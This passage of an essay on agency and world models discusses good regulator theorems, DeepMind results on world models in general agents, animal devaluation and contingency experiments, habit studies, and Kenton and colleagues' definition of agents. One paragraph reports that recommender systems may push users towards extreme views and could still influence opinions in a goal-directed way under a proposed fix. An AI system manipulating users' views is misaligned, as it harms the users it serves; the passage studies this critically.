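Wentworth's own repair relies on memory. The regulator receives evidence $X$ about the state $S$ and stores some information $M$. It later receives $Y$, which determines what game it is playing, and acts on $M$ and $Y$ alone. Wentworth proves that $M$ must be equivalent to $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would give to the possible states after seeing $X$. The proof assumes that the regulator decides optimally, receives its information in stages, and stores as little as it can. It also assumes that the games are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities require different play in at least one of them.

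The memory has to distinguish two pieces of evidence if they lead to different probabilities, because some game will then call for different play. Otherwise the best play is the same in every game, so a minimal memory won't distinguish them.

For example, suppose Oscar watches somebody load the box in the morning and has one push in the afternoon. Let $q$ be his probability that it is heavy. If he only ever has to get the box between 90 and 110 centimetres, he can forget everything except whether $q$ is above one half. Now suppose his neighbour sometimes announces, just before the push, that success with a light box will earn double. A push of 8 is then worth $q$ and a push of 6 is worth $2(1 - q)$, so he should choose 8 only if $q$ is above two thirds. After the announcement he should push 6 if $q$ is 0.6 and 8 if it is 0.7, so it is no longer enough to remember that $q$ is above one half.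 If the prizes vary enough, he has to remember $q$ itself.

This is a real model, but the conditions are demanding. Few real agents decide optimally or keep their memories to a minimum, and an agent that can see the load as it pushes has nothing to remember. $M$ is also only a belief about the box's current state and doesn't include what a push would do.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, do without these conditions by changing what it means to have a model. They start with an agent, its environment and a "good set" of their joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs. For example, if, within such a subset, a thermostat is on only when the room is between 19 and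 22 degrees, the observer can treat "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range, and switching off as a change of belief.

Their theorem covers every good regulator, but it allows the beliefs to be trivial. A machine that always pushes the box against a wall with a strength of 8 has one internal state, so an observer can credit it only with the belief that the load is one of those it might meet. Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different ones. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish regulators that predict from those that don't.

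### Agents with many goals

An agent with a wider range of goals reveals more. The rule $c + 5$ serves one target, 100 centimetres. An agent that can hit any target $z$ from the start must push with a strength of

$$u = c + \frac{z}{20}$$

An observer who names one target after another and records the agent's pushes can work out the whole event mapping, $d = 20(u - c)$, without seeing the box move. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for environments that involve chance and for agents that make mistakes.

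They assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely. Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They also assume that these probabilities never change, that the agent has at least two actions, and that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. They define a world model as an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of these probabilities with limited error.

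A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, either now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may also have to reach several in order, and the number of these sub-goals is the *depth* of the goal. "Slide the box to 100, then bring it back to 0, then slide it to 40" has a depth of 3. Goals can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and gives an action. Its *failure rate* is $\delta$ if, for every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$,

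$$P(\text{achieve } \psi \mid \pi) \ge (1 - \delta) \max_{\pi'} P(\text{achieve } \psi \mid \pi')$$

If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design or training.

Their procedure finds each probability by offering the agent a choice. Suppose the load shifts at random between pushes, so that a push of 6 from the start reaches 100 centimetres with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise stops at 60. An observer who doesn't know this probability asks Oscar to make the push ten times, dragging the box back after each. Oscar must first knock on the box if he chooses to aim for *at most* $k$ successes, or whistle if he chooses to aim for *more than* $k$. The observer needs to hear only this signal.

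With $k = 6$, "at most" has a 35% chance and "more than" has a 65% chance, so an ideal Oscar whistles. With $k = 7$, the chances are 62% and 38%, so he knocks. The switch comes at 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. If Oscar's failure rate is 0.5, he may choose an option that is only half as likely as the other, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8 and the estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

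By repeating this for every state, action and result, the observer obtains a complete world model. Richens and colleagues prove a limit on how far each estimate can be from the truth. If the true probability is $p$, then

$$\text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with ten trials has depth 21, so the theorem guarantees that the error in Oscar's case is at most 0.145. For a probability of one half, the guarantees are:

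| Goal depth $n$ | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. But the model may still be inaccurate about rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand tries, the probability in a perfect agent's model could be off by 0.0045 with goals of depth 101. That is more than four times the true probability, so the agent might behave as if the event were impossible.

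### What the theorem leaves out

A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, which only have to reach a goal state with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can infer no limit on any of the probabilities from these agents' choices, even when the choices are perfect. If every action had the same chance of success, every choice would be optimal, whether that chance was 1% or 99%. Oscar is a myopic agent when he has a single push. If he chooses 8 over 6, the observer learns that 8 is at least as likely to succeed, but not how likely either is. An observer could learn more by offering other bets. If Oscar would rather bet on his push than on drawing a red ball from an urn where 60 balls in 100 are red, he gives the push at least a 60% chance. The observer in the myopic theorem can't make this comparison because they have no known odds to start from.

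The assumption of complete observation is also restrictive. If Oscar can't see whether the box is full, the load is a hidden part of the state, and the theorem no longer applies. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about such hidden variables.

The experiment by Richens and colleagues supports their procedure more than their philosophical conclusion. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the procedure worked better than the theorem guarantees. But the agents had been built to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment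 therefore shows that the procedure can find an existing model, but not whether agents designed without one acquire one.

The recovered model is also a model of the real environment, but intention depends on the agent's own view of that environment. If Oscar wrongly believes the floor is smooth, his push of 6 still has a purpose. For such cases, Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the same procedure recovers the agent's own world model, provided its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. This variant is more useful for judging intention, but it assumes the agent has a model, which is the point at issue.

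An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's "Robust agents learn causal world models" (2024), concerns changes in the environment instead of changes of goal. Suppose a gauge on the box shows its weight. An agent that pushes harder when the gauge reads higher will do well until somebody turns the needle by hand. To keep doing well through enough such disturbances, an agent has to distinguish the gauge's reading from what slows the box. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that copes with a large enough set of these shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues observe that coping with such shifts takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals, because one often can't tell from $P_{ss'}(a)$ which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

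The 2024 proof covers decisions that don't change the variables on which success depends, just as a forecast doesn't change the weather. It therefore concerns the conditions an agent acts under. The 2025 theorem is the one relevant to how an agent's actions affect the thing it acts on.

### Acting without a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model. He built mobile robots in layers. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing to movement, and the robot had no central map for working out where it was. The feedback device that pushes the box with a strength of 3.5 and then checks where it is works on the same principle, but it needs several pushes and a chance to check the box's position between them. It would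 not help someone who could push only once or who had a patch of glue in the way.

Philosophers' favourite example is James Watt's governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, which reduces the steam. When a heavier load slows the engine down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the arms do not represent the engine's speed, because speed and arm angle continuously determine each other. He also argued that much of cognition might work the same way. William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve responds to the angle.

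Bechtel has the better case under an undemanding notion of representation, but this doesn't make the governor an intentional agent. The arm angle corresponds to the engine's current speed, but nothing in the mechanism corresponds to the speed the engine would reach if the valve opened further.

The governor isn't a counterexample to Conant and Ashby's theorem either, because it isn't optimal. It can respond to a new load only after the speed has changed. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior to responding to the cause of the disturbance. When cold air blows on a cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body produces heat before the brain cools. A fixed reflex could produce this response, so the cow need not have predicted anything.

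Learned policies are a harder case. A robot might learn by trial and error to push boxes to many targets without a built-in component for predicting results. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the success of such "model-free" agents has largely supported Brooks. But if the robot can handle long enough sequences of goals, their theorem applies, and its policy contains a world model anyway. Brooks's early robots had few goals, so their success is consistent with the theorem.

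### Information the agent contains and information it uses

An observer may recover a world model from an agent that never uses one to choose its actions, just as a tree's rings contain a record of past rainfall that the tree doesn't use. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it.

Two machines could push the box equally well by different methods. The first would look up the right push for each load and target in a long list. The second would use the formula $d = 20(u - c)$ and try different values of $u$ until the predicted distance fell in the goal region. An observer who saw only their pushes would infer the same mapping from load and target to push for both machines, but only the second would choose a push because of its predicted result.

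Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build and use a world model, and cite both DeepMind theorems in support. They consider the objection that an agent could look up its actions in a table instead, and reply that no realistic agent could store a table with an entry for every combination of circumstances and goals. Even the box would need 10,000 entries for 100 loads and 100 targets.

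This is a good reason to expect something more compact than a table, but a compact rule need not predict results. The rule $u = c + z/20$ replaces all 10,000 entries and goes straight from the desired result to the push. Engineers call this an inverse model, and they call a rule that goes from the push to its result a forward model. The two contain the same information here, but a machine that can only run the rule from result to push doesn't predict where the box will stop, so it can't detect an error when the box stops at 60. Tekülve and Schöner's painting robot also starts from a desired colour, but it compares what it sees with what it predicted. On a strict reading of the four-part account, a machine with only an inverse model narrowly fails.

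Opening the machines would settle the matter. If an experimenter changes the 20 to a 10 in the second machine's formula, that machine will push the light box with a strength of 11 to reach 100, and the box will end up at 200. The first machine has no single number that an experimenter could change to have this effect on every push. Researchers run similar tests on neural networks. In a network trained on a board game, for example, they alter the activity that seems to encode the position of the pieces and check whether the network's moves change as if the board had changed.

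Richens and colleagues warn that this method risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt consistently to such interventions amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. The warning seems too strong, because an experimenter can test whether the moves change in the right way without assuming that they will. Their own method works even when nobody can look inside the agent, but for that reason it can't distinguish the two machines.

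### What kind of representation

Brinck and Gärdenfors require more than recoverable information, since they hold that an animal has a representation only if it adds something to what its senses deliver. An animal that simply moves towards light has no representation, because the light triggers the movement. A chicken that sees a certain shape in the sky *as a hawk* has added something, so it can be mistaken. From there, Brinck and Gärdenfors distinguish levels of intentionality.

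| Level | What the agent needs | With the box |
|---|---|---|
| None | A reflex | A touch on the box sets off a push |
| Lowest | Cued representations | Oscar sees the box sag and takes it to be heavy |
| Intermediate | An inner world, and awareness of his own position | Indoors, he imagines different pushes and where each would leave the box |
| Highest | Detached self-awareness | He considers how he would move it if he hurt his back |

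A cued representation can extend slightly beyond what the animal senses. A cat waiting outside a mouse-hole represents a mouse it can't see, but the mouse's presence prompted the representation. By contrast, rats that find efficient routes through a maze seem to have a map that includes the food while they are still far from it. A chimpanzee that leaves a termite hill to look for a twig represents a tool that doesn't yet exist.

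The *inner world* is the organised collection of an agent's detached representations, including those of actions and their consequences. An agent can use it to try out actions without performing them, which is safer as long as the inner world is accurate. The agent must also connect the inner world to its actual situation. In Brinck and Gärdenfors's example, knowing that Liz Taylor has a dental appointment at noon on 1 April helps you only if you also know that you are Liz Taylor and that today is 1 April. Similarly, Oscar may know how to push a full box, but he must also know that the box in front of him is the full one.

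The four-part account belongs at the intermediate level. When Oscar predicts that a push will leave the box at 100 centimetres, he represents a state that doesn't exist yet, and the representation is detached even while he is looking at the box. The cat at the mouse-hole doesn't clearly qualify, because it predicts that the mouse will come out, not what its own pounce will do. The account doesn't require the highest level, because Oscar can choose a push by its result without thinking of himself as one object among others.

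Brinck and Gärdenfors are too strict about the lower levels when they claim that an animal with only cued representations must solve problems by trial and error, since feedback can also guide the animal. They also held in 1999 that only humans plan for needs they don't yet have. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues reported that western scrub-jays stored food in a compartment where they had previously gone without breakfast. Researchers still dispute what the birds represent, but it is no longer safe to claim there is no evidence of such planning in other animals.

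### How little of the patient is enough

A detached representation can still be very rough. Oscar doesn't need an exact value of $c$. A push of 6 puts the box between 90 and 110 centimetres for any $c$ from 0.5 to 1.5, and a push of 8 does so for any $c$ from 2.5 to 3.5. If every load falls in one of these ranges, he needs only two categories, "light" and "heavy". If he had to stop the box between 99 and 101 centimetres, he would need a much finer estimate, because a push of 6 would work only for $c$ between 0.95 and 1.05. How precisely an agent must represent the patient therefore depends partly on the size of the goal region.

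People seem to adjust what they represent in this way. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022), in "People construct simplified mental representations to plan", suggest that before people plan, they choose which parts of a problem to include. The best simplification maximises

$$\text{value} = U(\text{plan}) - C(\text{representation})$$

where $U$ is how well the resulting plan works in the *real* environment and $C$ grows with the number of details included. Suppose Oscar has to slide the box across a room full of crates, each extra metre costs him 1, and so does each crate he keeps in mind. He should include a crate if overlooking it would lead to a detour of 3 metres, and leave out the crates behind him.

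Ho and colleagues tested this with mazes on a computer screen. Participants moved a dot around obstacles to a goal and then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of the obstacles the model predicted they would include. In other versions, the researchers tested people's memory of the obstacles or hid the obstacles until people moved the mouse over them. The model again helped predict which ones people remembered or looked at, even after the researchers accounted for simpler explanations, such as how close an obstacle was to the route.

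These results are compatible with the theorem about general agents. An agent that can reach any goal in a maze needs information about the whole maze, but its plan for one goal can leave out most of that information. So Oscar may still have a model of the room even if he ignores nine crates out of ten.

The experiments don't show how people find a good simplification. Ho and colleagues' model starts from the complete maze to calculate which obstacles are worth including. A person who did the same would save no effort, because they would have to represent every obstacle to decide which ones to ignore. People presumably use a method that takes less computation, such as starting with a nearly empty maze and adding an obstacle when it blocks the plan.

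## Testing behaviour by changing outcomes and consequences

Researchers can rarely change a number inside an animal and observe the effect, so they change the animal's world instead. "The Intentionality of Animal Action", a 1990 paper by the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, gives two criteria for judging whether an animal acts from a desire for a result and a belief about how to get it. The behaviour must change when the value of the result changes (the desire criterion) and when the link between the action and the result changes (the belief criterion).

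Suppose Oscar has spent weeks on the smooth floor, where $c = 1$, pushing the box with a strength of 6 into the region from 90 to 110 centimetres. To apply the desire criterion, an observer asks him to put the box between 50 and 70 centimetres instead. He now needs a push with a strength between 3.5 and 4.5. If he chooses by the predicted result, he pushes with a strength of 4 and the box stops at 60. If the sight of the box triggers his usual push, he pushes with a strength of 6 and the box slides on to 100. To apply the belief criterion, the observer restores the old goal and tells him that the box is now on the rougher floor.

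| What changes | Goal-directed push | Habitual push |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| The goal, to 50–70 cm | 4 | 6 |
| The floor, to $c = 3$ | 8 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

If the goal and the floor change together, the old push happens to be right again, because $20(6 - 3) = 60$. The observer would learn nothing from that test, so it is safer to change one thing at a time.

### Making the food worthless

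Even if a rat presses a lever and hurries to the food tray, it may not have pressed in order to eat. Edward Thorndike, whom Blaisdell (2008) credits with the first general theory of this kind of learning, explained such behaviour without referring to what the animal expects. Under his law of effect, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, so the rat could press because food followed its earlier presses, without thinking of food now.

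In 1981, Christopher Adams and Dickinson found a way to separate the two explanations. Their hungry rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind free. They then used lithium chloride injections to make some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and the others ill after eating the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

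The lever delivered no food during this test. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that this prevents further learning. If pellets had still arrived, a rat could have pressed, tasted something disgusting and pressed less afterwards, which can weaken even a habit. To press less without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets were now bad.

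Abel and Ho regard this ability to combine a goal with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Their example of devaluation, however, is slightly off: they describe moving the water in a maze and seeing whether a rat stops going to the old place. This example belongs with the belief criterion, because the water is worth as much to the rat as before but the old route no longer leads to it.

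Adams (1982) had some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before devaluing the food. Devaluation reduced pressing in the first group, but the second group pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. The extra practice seems to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit, although the movement looked the same. In *What Behaviour is About*, Chappell (2005) asks whether animals act purposefully to achieve their goals or are mindless stimulus-response automatons. Adams's result is a good reason to ask this about each behaviour rather than each animal.

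Many psychologists explain the change by supposing that a goal-directed system and a habit system compete to control behaviour. The goal-directed system dominates early on, while repetition gradually strengthens the habit system. Studies of rats with brain damage support this view, because damage to some areas affects one system and largely spares the other.

### Breaking the link between action and result

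An experimenter can weaken the link without making the action pay any less. Let $A$ be a lever press and $O$ a drop of water. One measure of how much the water depends on the press is

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \neg A)$$

Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting water in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance in any second when it doesn't. The difference between these probabilities, $\Delta P$, is 0.05. If the experimenter also gives water after 5% of the seconds *without* a press, $\Delta P$ falls to zero, although pressing brings water as often as before. Lynn Hammond used schedules like these with thirsty rats in 1980, and they pressed much less when the water no longer depended on pressing.

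The free water could have reduced pressing by quenching the rats' thirst or by keeping them busy drinking. In 1989, Dickinson and Mulatero dealt with part of this problem by training rats to earn two different rewards with two different actions. When one reward also came free, the rats cut back more on the action that earned it, whereas being busy should have affected both actions alike. The rats might still have worked less for that food because they were full of it, so the experiment would be more convincing if experimenters also tested them later, with neither food on offer.

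Wayne Hershberger's chicks, which he described in 1986, faced a stranger problem. They had learned to feed from a particular bowl, and he put them in a runway where the bowl moved in the same direction as the chick at twice its speed. Suppose the bowl starts 100 centimetres away. If the chick runs 20 centimetres towards it, the bowl retreats by 40 and the gap grows to 120. If the chick runs 100 centimetres away, the bowl travels 200 and catches up. When $m$ is the distance the chick runs towards the food,

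$$\text{gap} = 100 + m$$

so the only way to close the gap is to make $m$ negative. The chicks kept running at the bowl, even after a great deal of training. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, put their success rate at about 30%. In a farmyard, running at food gets a chick to the food, and anyone would say it ran for that reason. The runway suggests that the sight of food draws a chick forward whatever the result.

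### The two-step task

Researchers who study people often use a quicker test from reinforcement learning. A *model-based* learner predicts where each action leads and uses that prediction to choose. A *model-free* learner keeps a running score for each action, which rises after a reward and falls without one. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task in 2011 that distinguishes the two.

In a simplified version, a person chooses button $A$ or $B$. Button $A$ leads to screen $X$ 70% of the time and to screen $Y$ otherwise, and $B$ does the reverse. Each screen sometimes pays out money, and the chances of a payout change slowly. Suppose the person presses $A$, gets the less likely screen, $Y$, and wins. A model-free learner raises its score for $A$ and presses $A$ again. A model-based learner raises its estimate for $Y$ instead. If its estimates are now 60% for $Y$ and 40% for $X$, then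 $B$ offers a $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$ chance of winning and $A$ only 0.46, so it switches to $B$. If the person reaches the less likely screen and doesn't win, the two learners again make opposite choices. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed a mixture of both patterns.

Thomas Akam and colleagues showed in 2015 that a model-free learner can produce the model-based pattern if it treats the last trial as part of its present situation. Suppose one screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates occasionally swap. If both screens were equally likely to be the better one beforehand, a win on $Y$ makes it 80% likely that $Y$ is better. If the rates don't swap before the next trial, pressing $B$ then wins about 57% of the time and pressing $A$ about 43%. With enough practice, the learner finds by trial and error that $B$ wins more often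 after a win on $Y$, and $A$ after a loss there. It stores these preferences without storing anything about where the buttons lead.

This is a particular worry with animals that train on the task for weeks. The belief criterion suggests a remedy, which is to tell a person that the buttons have exchanged destinations. A model-based learner can switch at once, whereas the imitator goes on using preferences that are now wrong until it has learned new ones. (With animals, the experimenter would need some way of showing them the new destinations separately from the rewards.)

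The task is also an uncertain measure of habit. de Wit and colleagues describe studies in which people with higher model-based scores adjusted better when a result lost its value, while model-free scores were unrelated to this adjustment. A high model-free score therefore doesn't establish that someone acts from habit, though a low model-based score may be informative.

### Trying to create habits in people

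Before 2018, one experiment had produced habits in people by training them for longer, as Adams did with rats. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for snacks and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, people pressed less for the snack they were tired of. After three days, being tired of a snack had less effect on how much they pressed for it.

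De Wit's group tried to produce the effect five times, and the last two attempts copied Tricomi's method closely.

| What people worked for | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
| Points towards cinema vouchers | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials |
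| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses |

In the shock experiment, people pressed a foot pedal to protect one wrist or the other. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one side. Responses to the signal for that side fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other side, and longer training made no significant difference. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but the people with the most training adjusted no worse than those with the least. In the other three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did.

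People may have formed habits in these experiments and overridden them. They sometimes responded for results they no longer wanted, especially in the two snack experiments. Most of the tasks also involved two responses, and rats that have a choice of responses during training can stay goal-directed even after extensive practice. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think about what they were doing. Three days may also be too short, since people in one diary study took an average of 66 days to form an everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254.

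De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment that is more persuasive than most of the laboratory ones. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale. The strength of their habit didn't predict how much stale popcorn they ate in a meeting room. The familiar place seems to have triggered the eating.

More recent laboratory studies have had some success in inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile phone game in which longer training did make people less sensitive to a loss in the outcome's value. The most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, although they had practised more and won more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour. The study excluded roughly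 half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in another, and nobody has yet checked its results against other tests of habit. Together, these studies make it unsafe to infer a habit from repetition alone, so an observer who has seen Oscar push the box many times still has to move the goal to find out why he pushes it.

Even then, a failure to adjust could reflect either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on these tests, and researchers had suspected that they form habits too easily. De Wit and colleagues think weak control is the better explanation, partly because the amount of practice barely affects healthy people's results on the same tests.

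### A definition based on adaptation

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, generalise the belief criterion into a definition. They count a system as an agent if it would have adopted a different policy had its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe doesn't count as an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

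They explain the method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1 - p)(1 - q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

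and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter now changes $p$ and $q$, makes sure the mouse is aware of the changes, and records what it does. A mouse that wants the cheese should behave like this:

| $p$ | $q$ | Chance if right | Chance if left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
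| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

As with the box, changing both things at once hides the adaptation.

To draw the causal diagram, let $D$ be the mouse's choice, $X$ its final position and $U$ whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these a *mechanism variable*, marked with a tilde, which fixes how it depends on its causes. Here $\tilde{X}$ stands for the value of $p$, $\tilde{U}$ for the value of $q$, and $\tilde{D}$ for the mouse's decision rule. Because the rule changes when $p$ or $q$ changes, the diagram contains

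$$D \to X \to U, \qquad \tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}, \qquad \tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$$

along with an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. The first chain follows the order of events. The arrows into $\tilde{D}$ run the other way, from what happens after the choice to the rule that makes it.

The experimenter can then identify the mouse's goal by cutting causal links. Suppose the mouse's chance of getting the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If it stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Now suppose its choice no longer affects its position. If it stops adapting to the location of the cheese, its earlier adaptation depended on what its choice could bring about. Together these results identify $D$ as the decision and $U$ as the goal. The ordinary contingency test can't identify them this way, since it starts from a result that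 the experimenter already suspects the animal wants.

Kenton and colleagues also use the method to question a proposal for safer recommender systems. Content recommenders may push users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. In 2021 Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and other colleagues suggested rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers build the model from past users' data, a change in how people react to content will change the model's predictions, and the recommender will then adopt a different policy. Such a recommender could still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

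The definition is broader than the four-part account. The mouse can become aware of a change through repeated trials, so a creature that learned a new habit each time would also qualify. Adams and Dickinson withheld food during their test to exclude this kind of relearning.

The result also depends on what we count as the system. A thermostat behaves the same way if somebody replaces its heater with a cooler, so by itself it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count a reinforcement learner's training process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. This is a sensible way to find where a system's apparent purpose came from, but it doesn't show whether the finished system predicts anything.

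It is also hard to distinguish a change of policy from a change of situation. Consider a machine that measures the friction $c$ and always pushes with a strength of $c + 5$. The machine has one fixed policy if $c$ is part of the situation, but its policy adapts if $c$ is part of how its actions affect the world. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a similar objection, that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. An observer can describe essentially the same system with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only when they are included. Kenton and colleagues accept a related limit, that the results depend on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves out the cheese, the method identifies the mouse's position as its goal.

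### How the tests mislead

An agent may relearn or adjust to results during the test. The device that pushes the box with a strength of 3.5, checks its position and pushes again seems to pass both tests. When the goal moves to 50–70 centimetres, it stops after one push, and on the rougher floor it keeps pushing until the box reaches 90. But it predicts nothing, so the observer should look only at the first push, before any result can guide the device. Rats are tested without food for the same reason, but they also learn during the test that pressing no longer produces food. The test therefore has to be short and needs a comparison group whose food is still good.

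An agent can also pass these tests without predicting from action to result. The rule $u = c + z/20$ gives the right first push for any target and either floor, but it goes straight from the desired result to the action. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) describes two theories of animal and human action that differ in the same way. In one, the thought of a goal calls to mind the action that produced it before. In the other, the agent first thinks of a possible action and then of its outcome. An animal of either kind could stop pressing a lever for a food that had become disgusting. Stopping after the food is devalued is therefore good evidence that the result matters to the agent, but weaker evidence that the agent compares its options by their predicted results.

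Failing a test can be equally misleading. Dickinson and Dawson found in the late 1980s that rats trained to work for a sugar solution while hungry adjust their behaviour when they are made thirsty instead, but only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. They first have to learn how rewarding the solution is when they are thirsty. An experimenter who tests rats without this experience might see no change and wrongly conclude that they act from habit.

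A single test also gives little evidence about which goal an agent has. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour reveals what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. If Oscar pushes with a strength of 4, he may want the box at 60 centimetres and think the floor is smooth, or want it at 20 and think the floor is rough. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), Bennett concludes that one-off observations cannot be interpreted and that researchers need to study whole classes of situations. Even then, some situations remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece or feed the mouse beforehand, but each answer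 leaves room for a more specific question. This matters less when the question is whether the mouse acts for *some* result, since it can pass both tests before anyone has settled exactly which result it wants.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff raised a more general objection in 1995. Scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation, so someone who thinks animals have beliefs can always explain away a failed test by changing another assumption. Hershberger's chicks, for example, did get food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that running at the bowl works. Allen and Bekoff also thought the tests took too little account of animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings.

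Heyes and Dickinson reply that they never claimed a single experiment could settle the matter. To counter the suggestion about the chicks, they cite a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal that had regularly come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked, and its pecking died away as the signal stopped predicting food. Once it had stopped pecking, the food returned, and so did the pecking. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. The argument is strong for the pigeon but weaker for the chicks, which may have backed away too seldom to discover what backing away would do.

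Their answer about natural surroundings is better. Evolution has fitted animals' reflexes to the places where they normally live, so a reflex will look rational there. The only way to distinguish it from a choice based on beliefs is to put the animal somewhere its usual response no longer works, as Hershberger did.

Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, thinks it is a mistake to insist on a definition before experiments begin. Chemists identified gold by properties such as its colour and density before they understood its atomic structure, and a strict early definition would have prejudged what gold was. Researchers could likewise use the two criteria as signs of intentional action, which later findings may lead them to revise. But Heyes and Dickinson are right that some results must count against an intentional explanation. Otherwise, people could apply one even to a sunflower turning towards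 the light.

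## Separating the intended result from the foreseen and the accidental

Suppose Oscar wants the box between 90 and 110 centimetres and knows that a push of 6 would put it there. The thought of moving it makes him so nervous that he stumbles against it with a strength of 6, and it slides to 100. He had the goal and the prediction, and the box reached the goal region, but he didn't put it there intentionally. Now suppose instead that he pushes it deliberately and wakes the neighbour, as he knew he would. He moved the box intentionally, but he wasn't trying to wake anyone. An observer who knows only what Oscar wanted, what he predicted and where the box stopped could get both cases wrong.

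### When the right reasons cause an accident

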